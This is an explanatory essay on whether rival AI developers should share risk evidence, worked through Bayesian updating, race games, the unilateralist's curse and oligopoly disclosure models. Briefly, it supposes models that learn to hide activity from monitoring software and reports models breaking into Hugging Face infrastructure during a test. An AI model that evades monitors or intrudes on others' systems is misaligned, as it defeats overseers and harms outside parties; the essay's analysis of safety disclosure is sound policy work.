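# Whether Competing AI Developers Should Share What They Know About Risk

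## What developers know about risk, and why telling rivals is a strategic choice

Developers of the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, but much of what they find stays inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists some of what developers know and outsiders often do not, including the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Commercial considerations often make this information hard to share. The report focuses on governments and researchers, who have to make decisions without this evidence. Rival developers lack it too, and they may be about to make a mistake that another developer has already made.

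Suppose developer A tries a new training method, and its tests suggest that models trained this way learn to hide their activity from the software that monitors them. A drops the method. A rival, B, has independently found the same method and plans to use it next month in a much larger training run. A could warn B, and the warning might prevent an accident that would hurt both companies and many other people. But B would also learn that A had got the method working, that A has since dropped it and lost some weeks, and perhaps how A's tests detect the hiding. B would also have to judge whether the warning is true, since A would gain if B stopped.

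### Four kinds of information

A's warning contains several kinds of information, which affect a rival differently. Part of it is evidence that a technology is dangerous, such as a test result or the record of an accident. That evidence would matter to B even if A were not a competitor. The warning also reveals something about how capable A's models are, and so how far ahead or behind B is. If A explains its tests, it shares technical knowledge about training methods as well as safety techniques. B also learns what A is doing, namely that it has dropped the method.

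In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) judged openness about safety measures and about an organisation's goals to be plausibly good for people alive now and for later generations. He was more worried about openness in source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could tighten the race and make it harder for anyone to pause near the end to test a safety mechanism. He was writing mainly about release to the whole world, so his ranking applies only partly to private disclosure between two companies.

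The industry sorts information about risk differently. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange three categories of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes these as vulnerabilities (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model) and "capabilities of concern" (such as help with making biological weapons). The first two are mostly evidence of danger, while the third borders on information about how capable a company's own models are. None of the three covers a company's plans or pauses.

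Knowledge about risk also overlaps with knowledge that could help competitors or be misused. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper about government AI safety institutes, points out that research to make systems safer also makes them more reliable, and therefore more useful. Testing for a dangerous ability often requires a technique for eliciting it, which someone else could misuse. Leaked test results can point a competitor to a line of research that it had not thought promising.

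A single announcement can reveal all four kinds of information. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed what it was doing when it said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026) links the decision to two developments. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, which is evidence of danger. Tests also indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, which gave rivals an idea of how far OpenAI had got. Liu's *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the know-how. OpenAI had built a multi-stage monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious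 activity, and the system used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Liu also reports that some online commenters asked how anyone outside could check OpenAI's safety claims, and that one wondered whether other labs would start to cite safety when a training run had simply gone badly.

### How a report changes a rival's mind

How far a report should move B is a matter of probability. Before hearing anything, B has some estimate of the chance that the method is dangerous, which statisticians call its prior. Say it is 20 percent. Suppose too that A's test raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous methods and, wrongly, for 10 percent of safe ones. If B learns that the alarm went off, it should compare the two ways in which that could have happened:

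(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

The updated probability is about 67 percent. If B will use any method that is less than 50 percent likely to be dangerous, learning of the alarm reverses its decision. Until A shares it, the alarm is a private signal, evidence about risk that one developer has and its rivals lack. Pooling means sharing such signals so that every developer decides on the combined evidence.

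A signal is informative only to the extent that it changes what the recipient believes (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014, *Value of information in noncooperative games*). If B thinks A would send the warning whatever its test had found, then B considers the warning equally likely whether the method is dangerous or safe. The 0.8 and the 0.1 in the formula become the same number, and B's estimate stays at 20 percent, so even a true warning is worthless to B.

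### A race in which everyone shares the harm

A has an incentive to mislead because the two companies are competing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this competition as a technological race in which the company that finishes first gets the largest reward. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

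An invented example shows why firms might run such a race against their own interest. Two firms choose at the same time whether to develop slowly or fast, and the winner takes a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same speed, but a firm that goes fast alone has a 90% chance. Each firm that goes fast also raises the risk of a disaster that would strike both, which lowers each firm's expected payoff by 30. In each cell, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

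| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A goes fast** | 60, −20 | −10, −10 |

If B goes slow, A can raise its expected prize from 50 to 90 by going fast. The added danger brings an expected loss of 30 to each developer, but A considers only its own loss, so it comes out 10 ahead. A also gains 10 by going fast if B goes fast, since it gets −10 instead of −20. B faces the same choice. Both therefore go fast and get −10 each, although each would get 50 if both went slow.

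Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching alone. "Both fast" is the only equilibrium in the table. If each firm had to bear the full loss of 60 that its own speed causes, neither would gain by going fast, so both would go slow. They would also go slow if speed did not affect who won.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much danger another month of delay must remove before each of three developers will accept it. If one rule bound all of them, the threshold would be r, the rate at which they discount money that arrives a month later. A developer in a race requires Nr + κ(N−1)π, where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer counts only one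 Nth of the hazard that its speed adds, and the second term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With Gan's numbers, a month's delay must lower the total hazard by 0.0025 under the common rule and by 0.083 in a race, about 33 times as much. That ratio is illustrative, because Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into research, but the threshold is always higher in a race when there are two or more developers and the prize favours speed.

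How well the picture fits AI is debatable. Askell and her co-authors concede that coming first may be worth less than people suppose, since a latecomer can copy the front-runner and learn from its mistakes. They also think drug companies, which gain from speed too, most likely avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. Real races also involve repeated decisions, so a firm can reward a rival's restraint and punish a lack of it. What each firm knows about the other's conduct then matters a good deal, whereas in the table it does not matter because going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does.

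The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. A factory that pollutes a river may harm only the people downstream. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts that case with an AI catastrophe, which would also harm the racing firms and so gives them a selfish reason for care that the factory lacks. Papers disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to end the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that low risk leads two firms to race forever and that high risk rules this out, even though the firms in their model care only about their own lost profits. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a rising risk of catastrophe does not halt the race.

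### When knowing more makes things worse

Someone who decides alone cannot expect to lose by learning more, because they can always ignore what they learn. Bertschinger and colleagues trace the standard version of this idea to a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, and show that it breaks down when there are several players. The others adjust to what a player knows, and their adjustments can leave that player worse off.

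Both outcomes are possible in the race above. Going fast raises a firm's expected prize by 40, so a firm will go fast as long as it thinks its own share of the added danger is below 40. Suppose A's tests show that the true figure is 45, but B still believes it is 30 and goes fast. A's best response is to go slow, for an expected payoff of 10 − 45 = −35. If A had told B, and B had believed it, both would have gone slow and received 50 each. The warning helps both firms in this case, so A has good reason to give it.

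In the reverse case, both firms believe the figure is 45 and plan to go slow, but A's tests show that it is only 20. If A says nothing, it goes fast alone and can expect 90 − 20 = 70. If it shares the result, both go fast and each can expect 50 − 40 = 10. Sharing leaves both firms worse off than if neither had run the test, even though the result was accurate and B was right to believe it. Without the test, both would have gone slow and had 50 each. Firms that see the same evidence tend to make the same choice, and in a race that can mean everyone speeds up.

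Learning what a rival is doing can harm a firm. Bertschinger and colleagues use the example of two manufacturers who decide at the same moment how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. In equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one manufacturer sees the other's decision before making its own, and the other knows this. The first mover makes 6 units. The second can do no better than make 3, so its profit falls to 9 while the first mover's rises to 18. The second would have been better off not looking, but once it has seen the first mover's decision, it cannot credibly act as if it had not.

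The theory is simpler in two special cases, according to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020). Members of a team, who all want the same thing, do not face the problem. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, extra information cannot hurt the side that gets it, so nobody gains by informing an opponent. AI developers are somewhere between the two. They are something like a team because they would suffer the same disaster, but they are also opponents competing for the same prize.

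When a developer considers telling a rival what it knows, it can ask whether sharing would lead to better decisions across both developers, counting the outsiders who would also bear the harm, and whether sharing would benefit itself. In the race above, the answer to both questions was yes for the bad news and no for the good. The two answers can also differ. If A spent a year on its test for hidden behaviour and then gave it to B, B's models might well become safer, but B would also save a year of work, which could put A at a competitive disadvantage.

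## Pooling test results: better estimates, and developers that act alike

The effects of pooling are easiest to see when two developers have no reason to mislead each other. Suppose a new technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and developers A and B each test it once. Each test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the two tests' errors are independent. Each developer deploys the technology if it estimates that the chance of danger is below some threshold.

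The initial probability of danger is 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. A dangerous technology passes a test 20 percent of the time and a safe one 80 percent of the time, so a "safe" result divides the odds of danger by four and a "danger" result multiplies them by four. A developer that knows only its own result puts the probability of danger at 0.10 after "safe" and 0.63 after "danger". If the developers pool their results, the estimate is 0.03 after two "safe" results and 0.87 after two "danger" results. A "safe" and a "danger" result cancel out, leaving the estimate at 0.30.

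While results stay private, developers behave the same with a threshold of 0.2 as with one of 0.4. The probability of danger is 0.10 after a "safe" result and 0.63 after a "dangerous" one, so under either threshold each developer deploys only if its own result is "safe". If the technology is dangerous, at least one developer deploys it 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²) and both do 4 percent of the time (0.2²). Once the developers pool their results, the threshold makes a large difference.

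| | Someone deploys a dangerous technology | Both deploy a dangerous technology | Someone deploys a safe technology | Both deploy a safe technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private results, either threshold** | 36% | 4% | 96% | 64% |
| **Pooled results, threshold 0.2** | 4% | 4% | 64% | 64% |
| **Pooled results, threshold 0.4** | 36% | 36% | 96% | 96% |

Pooling changes these outcomes only when the tests disagree, which happens 32 percent of the time. With private results, the developer with the "safe" result deploys and the other holds back. Pooling the results gives both an estimate of 0.30, so both hold back if their threshold is 0.2 and both deploy if it is 0.4.

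For the cautious pair, pooling prevents most accidents but also keeps about a third of safe technologies off the market. A threshold of 0.2 suits a developer that gains 1 from deploying a safe technology and loses 4 from deploying a dangerous one, because the expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of danger is 0.2. With private results, such a developer's expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.32. Pooling raises this to 0.40 because the developer gains more from avoiding accidents than it loses from missed opportunities.

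For the bolder pair, the chance that someone deploys a dangerous technology is still 36 percent, but now whenever one developer deploys it, the other does too, so the expected number of such deployments rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The second deployment makes no difference if one is enough to cause the catastrophe, but it matters if each adds harm, for example because each company's model helps a different group of criminals.

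The bolder developers still gain from pooling by their own measure, because they also deploy safe technologies more often, but outsiders may lose. Suppose a dangerous deployment causes the developer a loss of 1.5, which is why its threshold is 0.4, but causes a total harm of 4 across everyone. Counting all of the harm, the two developers' decisions are worth 0.64 in total with private results and only 0.48 with pooled ones, because with private results one "danger" result at least kept one of the developers from deploying.

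Thresholds outside this range give different results. Two very cautious developers, with a threshold of 0.05, would never deploy based on their own test alone, but they would deploy if they pooled two "safe" results. Two reckless developers, with a threshold of 0.7, would deploy whatever their own test found, unless they pooled two "danger" results. If A's threshold is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, B deploys whenever the pooled results are mixed, and the chance that someone deploys a dangerous technology is 36 percent with or without pooling.

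### The unilateralist's curse

When developers keep their test results private, a dangerous technology stays off the market only if every developer's test catches it, and each additional developer makes that less likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. This happens in their model even though every actor wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it.

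In the model, a step has a true value V. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one actor alone takes the step 16 percent of the time. The chance that someone takes it is 29 percent with two actors, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten. The average of the actors' estimates gets more accurate as the group grows, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone takes the step, gets further from the truth. The same thing happens in the winner's curse, where the highest bidder at an auction tends to pay too much.

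One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. Others may have made the same discovery and kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat thought that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and prompted Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that the landowner Thomas Austin was wrong to release a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so and had not.

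*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where the least cautious developer might determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the first developer to deploy is not necessarily the one least worried about danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's becomes more willing to deploy first as the harm it expects from a catastrophe increases. Convincing such a developer that the technology is dangerous could therefore make it deploy sooner.

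The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A joint pause in AI development would have the same weakness if it lasted only as long as every developer took part, because the developer with the lowest estimate of the danger would decide when it ended.

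The two-developer example can be used to compare several remedies. The threshold is still 0.2, but now assume that one deployment brings the whole gain of 1 or the whole loss of 4, whoever makes it. The expected result is 0.24 if each developer acts on its own test, 0.32 if they agree in advance that only A may decide, using only A's test, and 0.40 if they pool their results. It is also 0.40 if deployment requires both to vote for it and each votes according to its own test, even though neither has shown the other any evidence. With a threshold of 0.4, the curse does not arise, because a technology with mixed results is then worth deploying and the more optimistic developer is right to go ahead.

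An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking how good the step would be if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a naive actor goes ahead whenever it estimates the value to be above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. In the two-developer example, A's decision makes a difference only if B holds back, which suggests that B's result was "danger" and that the true estimate is 0.30. But this works only if B is acting on its own test result. If both developers hold back for this reason, neither ever deploys, however safe the technology is.

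Sharing evidence avoids such guesswork, but communication takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and the evidence may be dangerous to spread. People who have seen the same facts can also go on disagreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same prior and know each other's current estimates. In the two-developer example, sharing only the estimates of 0.10 and 0.63 would be enough to reach agreement, because each developer could infer the other's test result from its estimate. Real developers start from different priors, and each would have to trust that the other's stated estimate was honest.

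Voting has its own difficulties, such as deciding who gets a vote. If only those able to take a step can vote on it, the group excludes anyone who decided long ago that the step was a bad idea and never developed the ability to take it, such as a developer that dropped a dangerous line of research. A participant may also want to vote but plan to go ahead whatever the outcome. Groups have still managed to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

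Some critics doubt that the curse does much harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, builds on the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess of it may have done good. That second point applies poorly to AI developers, because a race adds to the pressure to act alone.

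### When pooled results are worth less than they seem

Two developers that buy the same benchmark, or write their tests from the same published research, may miss the same problem. Suppose the two tests are certain to agree in half of all cases and err independently in the other half. Two "safe" results then lower the probability of danger to 0.07, compared with 0.03 for independent tests. Pooling still helps developers with a threshold of 0.2, but less than it does when tests are independent. It cuts the chance that anyone deploys a dangerous technology from 28 percent to 12 percent, compared with a cut from 36 percent to 4 percent for independent tests. Pooling would have no effect if the tests always agreed.

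Developers that overlook the overlap can be worse off than if they had never pooled their results. With a threshold of 0.05, they would deploy after two "safe" results because they believed the risk was 0.03, when it was 0.07. Sharing can also create the overlap. If A gives B its test along with the result, B may use that test on its next model and stop developing its own.

Developers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose A has tested the technology and found it safe, while B has not tested it. B hears of A's result, adopts A's risk estimate of 0.10, and tells others that it puts the risk at about 0.10. If A takes this to mean that B has also run a clean test, A lowers its own estimate to 0.03, even though only one test has been run. It is therefore safer for developers to share test results and their sources than to share conclusions.

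Pooling also weakens the incentive to test. Without any test, a developer with a threshold of 0.2 would not deploy, because the prior probability of danger is 0.3. One test raises its expected gain from 0 to 0.32, and a second raises it only to 0.40. Suppose each test reduces the payoff of the developer that runs it by 0.1. A developer on its own will run one test. A developer that can see its rival's result would gain only 0.08 from adding its own, so it will not run one. The second test would add 0.16 to the two developers' combined gain, more than the 0.1 reduction, but neither would gain enough individually to run it. Both then act on a single test, and when the technology is dangerous, they both deploy it 20 percent of the time.

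More communication can even make a whole field less reliable. Zollman simulated groups of scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Each scientist learned from their own experiments and from those of some or all of their colleagues. If a good new method has bad luck in its first trials and everybody sees the results, everybody may drop it. Nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. In a group that communicates less, someone is likely to miss the bad results and keep testing the method. Zollman found that in some settings scientists did better as a group when they knew less about each other's results, though they took longer to reach a conclusion.

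This is a weak argument for secrecy. The effect fades when the new method is clearly better than the old one or when each scientist collects more data, and it disappears in many versions of the simulation. It might still apply to AI safety methods if trials are few and expensive and the methods differ only slightly. The two-developer example has a similar problem. With a threshold of 0.2, both developers abandon a safe technology 4 percent of the time if they keep results private and 36 percent if they pool them. The mistake is permanent if nobody tests the abandoned technology again.

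### Firms with opposed interests

So far neither developer has cared whether its rival does well. Economists have studied firms that do care, mostly in oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers). In the standard models, each firm has a private signal about something that affects profits, such as the strength of demand, and decides whether to share it with competitors.

Suppose two firms do not know whether demand will be 10 above or 10 below its usual level, which are equally likely. Each has a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. Firm i adjusts its action (its output, say) by an amount aᵢ and its rival by aⱼ. The adjustment changes its profit on average by

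(θ − aᵢ − c·aⱼ) × aᵢ

where θ is the change in demand, either +10 or −10, and c measures how much the rival's action hurts. Its best adjustment is half of what it expects θ − c·aⱼ to be.

If c is positive, a firm wants to do less when its rival does more, and economists call the actions strategic substitutes. The usual example is firms choosing how much to produce, where c is 1 if their products are identical. If c is negative, a firm wants to move the same way as its rival, and the actions are strategic complements. Prices are usually complements, since a firm can charge more when its competitor does. The table gives the average profit a firm makes by reacting to its information.

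| | Neither shares | Both share | This firm shares, rival does not | Rival shares, this firm does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements, c = −0.5** | 10.9 | 23.5 | 16.0 | 20.2 |
| **Weak substitutes, c = 0.5** | 7.6 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| **Strong substitutes, c = 1** | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Sharing gives each firm a better estimate of demand, which helps it in every row. It also makes the firms' actions more alike. When c is −0.5, this similarity also helps, and a firm does better by sharing whether or not its rival shares. When c is 1, both firms expand into the same strong market and drive down the price. They lose more from this than they gain from the better estimates, so they are worse off than if neither had shared.

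The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by reading its rival's forecast while withholding its own. Sharing would therefore need an agreement that lets a firm see its rival's forecast only if it shares its own.

These rows reproduce the main results of the literature. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985), Gal-Or showed that when firms choose output and are unsure about demand, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share, however closely their signals are related. In *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1985), Xavier Vives found that two firms selling competing products do best to share if they compete on price and to conceal if they compete on output. He also found that the firms competing on output always share less than would be best for society.

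*Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly* (Raith, 1996) presents a general model that covers almost all of the earlier ones and traces their conflicting results to a few simple forces. *Information sharing in oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri) gives Raith's condition for an industry-wide agreement to raise profits. When the uncertainty is about something that affects all firms alike, c must be below 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. The limit is about 0.67 for two firms and 0.18 for ten, so firms in a crowded industry gain from a common pool only if their products are quite different. Smaller groups may share even when the whole industry would not. Two firms that exchange signals privately can learn something about what the others are likely to do without making the others' actions more like their own.

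Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that the incentives reverse when firms have private information about their own costs rather than about demand. Firms that compete on output then want to share, and firms that compete on price want to conceal. Information about whether a technology is dangerous is closer to information about demand, because the answer affects every developer, while information about a developer's own capabilities is closer to information about costs.

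### Overreacting to what everyone knows

If people want to match each other, they can also give shared information too much weight. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large group in which each person wants to act in line with the facts and also in line with everyone else. Each has a private signal, x, and sees a public one, y. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α, the private signal has precision β, and the desire to match has weight r (between 0 and 1), each person's best action is

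(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β)

Someone who cared only about the facts would weight each signal by its precision. The factor 1 − r reduces the weight on the private signal because the public signal better predicts what others will do.

Suppose r is 0.75 and private signals are ten times as precise as the public one. The best estimate of the truth would give the public signal 9 percent of the weight, but people give it 29 percent. The average squared error of their actions is then about a third higher than it would be with no public signal. Each person is acting rationally, but in this model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so the group gets nothing in return for the extra error.

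Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that this would rarely happen. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. Central banks, the case Morris and Shin had in mind, usually know more about the economy than any single trader. AI may be different, because a developer that has tested its own model for months might well have evidence eight times as precise as a vague public report of an accident at a rival.

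Morris, Shin and Tong's reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the criticism but pointed out that signals can share an error. In their example, two people's estimates contain the same mistake, such as a flawed piece of conventional wisdom. A central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains some of that mistake, or a noisier one that is free of it. In one version, the best estimate has half the error variance of the noisier one, but people who hear it end up with an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if they hear the noisier one. The result depends on how much of the mistake is in the bank's best estimate. Svensson noted that publishing this estimate helps if the bank's source contains no more of the mistake than people's own estimates do. For developers with similar tests, a rough result from an unfamiliar method may be more useful than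 a precise one from a method they already use.

Sometimes a group should give public information less weight than its precision alone would justify. Morris and Shin describe an example by the economist Roy Radner, in which two members of a team lose more if they make the same mistake than if they make opposite ones. The team does best if each member relies more on private information than someone deciding alone would. Two developers are in a similar position if an accident at either one would make an accident at the other worse, although they don't have a common goal as a team does.

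*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that whether public information is harmful depends on how much people want to match each other compared with how much matching is good for the group. When one company's investment makes everyone else's more productive, companies match too little, and better public information always helps. Public information does harm in Morris and Shin's model because they assume that matching has no value to society.

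### Which case AI developers are in

Pausing looks like a strategic complement, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to its rival, while two that pause together lose much less. Deploying can be a complement too, if one deployment is enough to cause a catastrophe. Once B has deployed, A's restraint no longer protects anyone, so A may as well do the same. In both situations, each developer wants to do what the other does. If the reasoning about price-setting firms also applies here, developers should be fairly willing to share evidence of danger.

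Launching a product is often more like choosing how much to produce. The more rivals sell a similar model, the less each can charge, so profits fall when good news leads them all to enter the same market. The invented race between a slow and a fast developer fits neither case, because going fast gained a firm 10 whatever its rival did. A real decision to deploy combines several of these effects, and their relative strength probably varies by product.

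The economic models also leave out some things that matter for AI. In most of them, firms decide whether to share their signals before seeing them, and then report them truthfully. But a developer usually knows its test result before it decides whether to tell anyone. The models also leave out harm to outsiders, as does the table for the invented race.

In the invented race, accurate good news could leave both firms worse off. Angeletos and Pavan show that both private and public information can do this harm when the outcome would be bad even if everyone knew all the facts, because information brings people's behaviour closer to what it would be in that case.

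Winner-takes-all races do not fit the split between substitutes and complements. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) models two firms that both pay for their efforts, but only the one that makes the greater effort wins the prize. A firm's best response is to try slightly harder than its rival until winning would cost more than the prize is worth, and then to give up. If both firms know the prize is worth 100 to each of them, they spend an average of 100 in total and expect no profit. A firm with private information about the prize can keep some of the prize's value as profit.

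In this model, sharing is always the worse choice when each firm decides for itself. If the prize has the same value for both firms and each knows something about that value, they also never agree to share as an industry, and sharing would make them try harder on average. If the value differs from firm to firm, they are indifferent to an agreement, and sharing makes them try less hard. Kovenock and colleagues treat effort in a research race as something that may benefit the public. If AI developers put in effort by cutting short their safety tests, the public would want them to put in less.

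## Racing to be first when the project may be bad for everyone

Firms in the contests just described compete by trying harder, but firms can also compete by acting sooner. Each then has to decide how much evidence to collect before acting, knowing that a rival could win while it waits. Economists call this a preemption race when most of the reward goes to whoever acts first. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) ask whether firms in such a race should have to disclose their failures.

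All the firms in the model are considering the same common-value project, such as a drug based on a new compound or a new way of training AI models. The project is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, and none knows which. Investing has a cost that a firm cannot recover. Only the first firm to invest earns anything, and only if the project is good.

While waiting, each firm keeps testing the project for free. Only a bad project can fail a test, and it eventually will, at a random time, so a firm that sees a failure gives up. Each failure becomes public immediately with probability x and otherwise stays secret forever. Investments are always public.

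No firm ever gets proof that the project is good, but each grows more confident as time passes without a failure. Let p be the prior probability that the project is good and λ the rate at which a bad project fails in each firm's tests. A firm that can see n firms' results, and has seen no failure by time t, puts the probability that the project is good at

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−nλt))

Suppose there are two firms, the prior is 0.5, λ is 1, the prize is 1 and investing costs 0.8. A firm breaks even if it is 80 percent confident. If both firms disclose every failure, they reach 80 percent at about t = 0.69. A firm relying only on its own tests would be 67 percent confident by then and wouldn't reach 80 percent until about t = 1.39.

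### Why hidden failures make firms wait

With full disclosure, both firms try to invest at 0.69, and which one gets the project is random. Each would prefer to wait for more evidence, but its rival would then invest first.

Now suppose that the firms disclose nothing and both plan to invest at 1.39, when each is 80 percent confident. If the project is good, both are still in the race and each wins half the time. If it is bad, there is a 75 percent chance that the rival has already seen a failure and quietly dropped out, which leaves the other firm to win unopposed. A firm with clean tests therefore wins 50 percent of the time if the project is good and 87.5 percent of the time if it is bad. Once it learns that it has won, it should revise its estimate:

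(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.875) ≈ 0.70

That is too low to justify a cost of 0.8. This is the winner's curse in a preemption race. Being first is bad news about the project, because rivals may have held back after learning something unfavourable. Disclosure removes the curse because, if each firm can see its rivals' failures, winning is a matter of luck and provides no information about the project.

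A later shared date does not solve the problem, because either firm could then gain by investing slightly before the other. In equilibrium, each firm picks its date at random, from 1.39 onwards. The longer neither firm invests, the more likely it is that the rival has dropped out, which lowers a firm's confidence. Its own additional clean tests offset this exactly, so a firm still in the race stays 80 percent confident.

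| Share of failures disclosed | Earliest date of investment | Average date of first investment, if anyone invests | Chance that a bad project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.39 | 1.82 | 25% |
| **Half** | 1.01 | 1.28 | 25% |
| **All** | 0.69 | 0.69 | 25% |

The last column does not change. Disclosure gives firms better evidence at any given moment, but they respond by investing sooner, at the same level of confidence. Expected profit is zero in every row because if a firm could expect more, a rival would invest slightly earlier to beat it. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that disclosure does not affect welfare, which they define as the firms' combined profit, when the firms are symmetric and the winner takes all. This result holds for any number of firms.

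Sharing evidence is valuable to firms that can also slow down together, but a race wastes the information. Suppose the two firms could agree on a date and discount the future at 10 percent per unit of time. With full disclosure, they would do best to wait until about time 2.2, and a bad project would go ahead only about 1 percent of the time. If they still hid their failures, they would wait until about time 4.5, and the project would be worth about a quarter less to them.

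### The advantage of the firm that discloses less

The outcome changes when one firm is more open than the other. Suppose A hides all its failures, B discloses all of its own, and both know this. B can rely only on its own tests, so it will not invest before time 1.39. A sees both sets of results and is 80 percent confident by 0.69, but it has no reason to hurry because B is not ready. By 1.39, A is 94 percent confident. Its expected profit is 0.075, while B's is zero.

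A has no better technology than B and does no more testing. It leads because B discloses its failures and A does not. If A began to disclose its failures too, B would learn as fast as A, both would rush to invest at 0.69, and A's profit would fall to zero. If B then stopped disclosing, B would become the leader. A firm in this race never gains by disclosing unless someone pays it to, and it loses by disclosing if its rival is open. It can lose profit this way even when the information it shares is purely about danger and reveals no technical secrets.

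A reciprocal agreement would not help these two firms, because they earn nothing whether both disclose or neither does. In the demand-forecasting example, by contrast, some pairs of firms did better if both shared than if neither did. The two firms here have the highest combined profit when they are as unequal in openness as possible. This inequality also makes accidents less common. If A hides everything and B hides nothing, A uses its security to test for longer, and a bad project goes ahead about 6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when the firms are equally open or equally secretive.

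A rule that makes both firms more open by the same amount can therefore reduce their combined profit. Suppose the cost of investing is 0.6, and that A discloses none of its failures while B discloses half. A regulator requires each to disclose 50 percentage points more, so A now discloses half and B discloses all. A learns more from B, but B also learns more from A, is ready sooner, and forces A to hurry. If the winner takes all, the firms' combined profit falls from 0.033 to 0.027. If the second firm also earns 0.3 when the project is good, the same rule raises their combined profit from 0.321 to 0.329.

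Such a rule is not always harmful when competition is severe. With the original cost of 0.8, it would raise combined profit from 0.038 to 0.046 even though the winner takes all. Firms need a lot of evidence to justify this higher cost, so what A learns from B matters more than the lost time. Firm A gets the whole gain, so a firm that is less open than its rival might lobby for stricter disclosure rules that apply to both.

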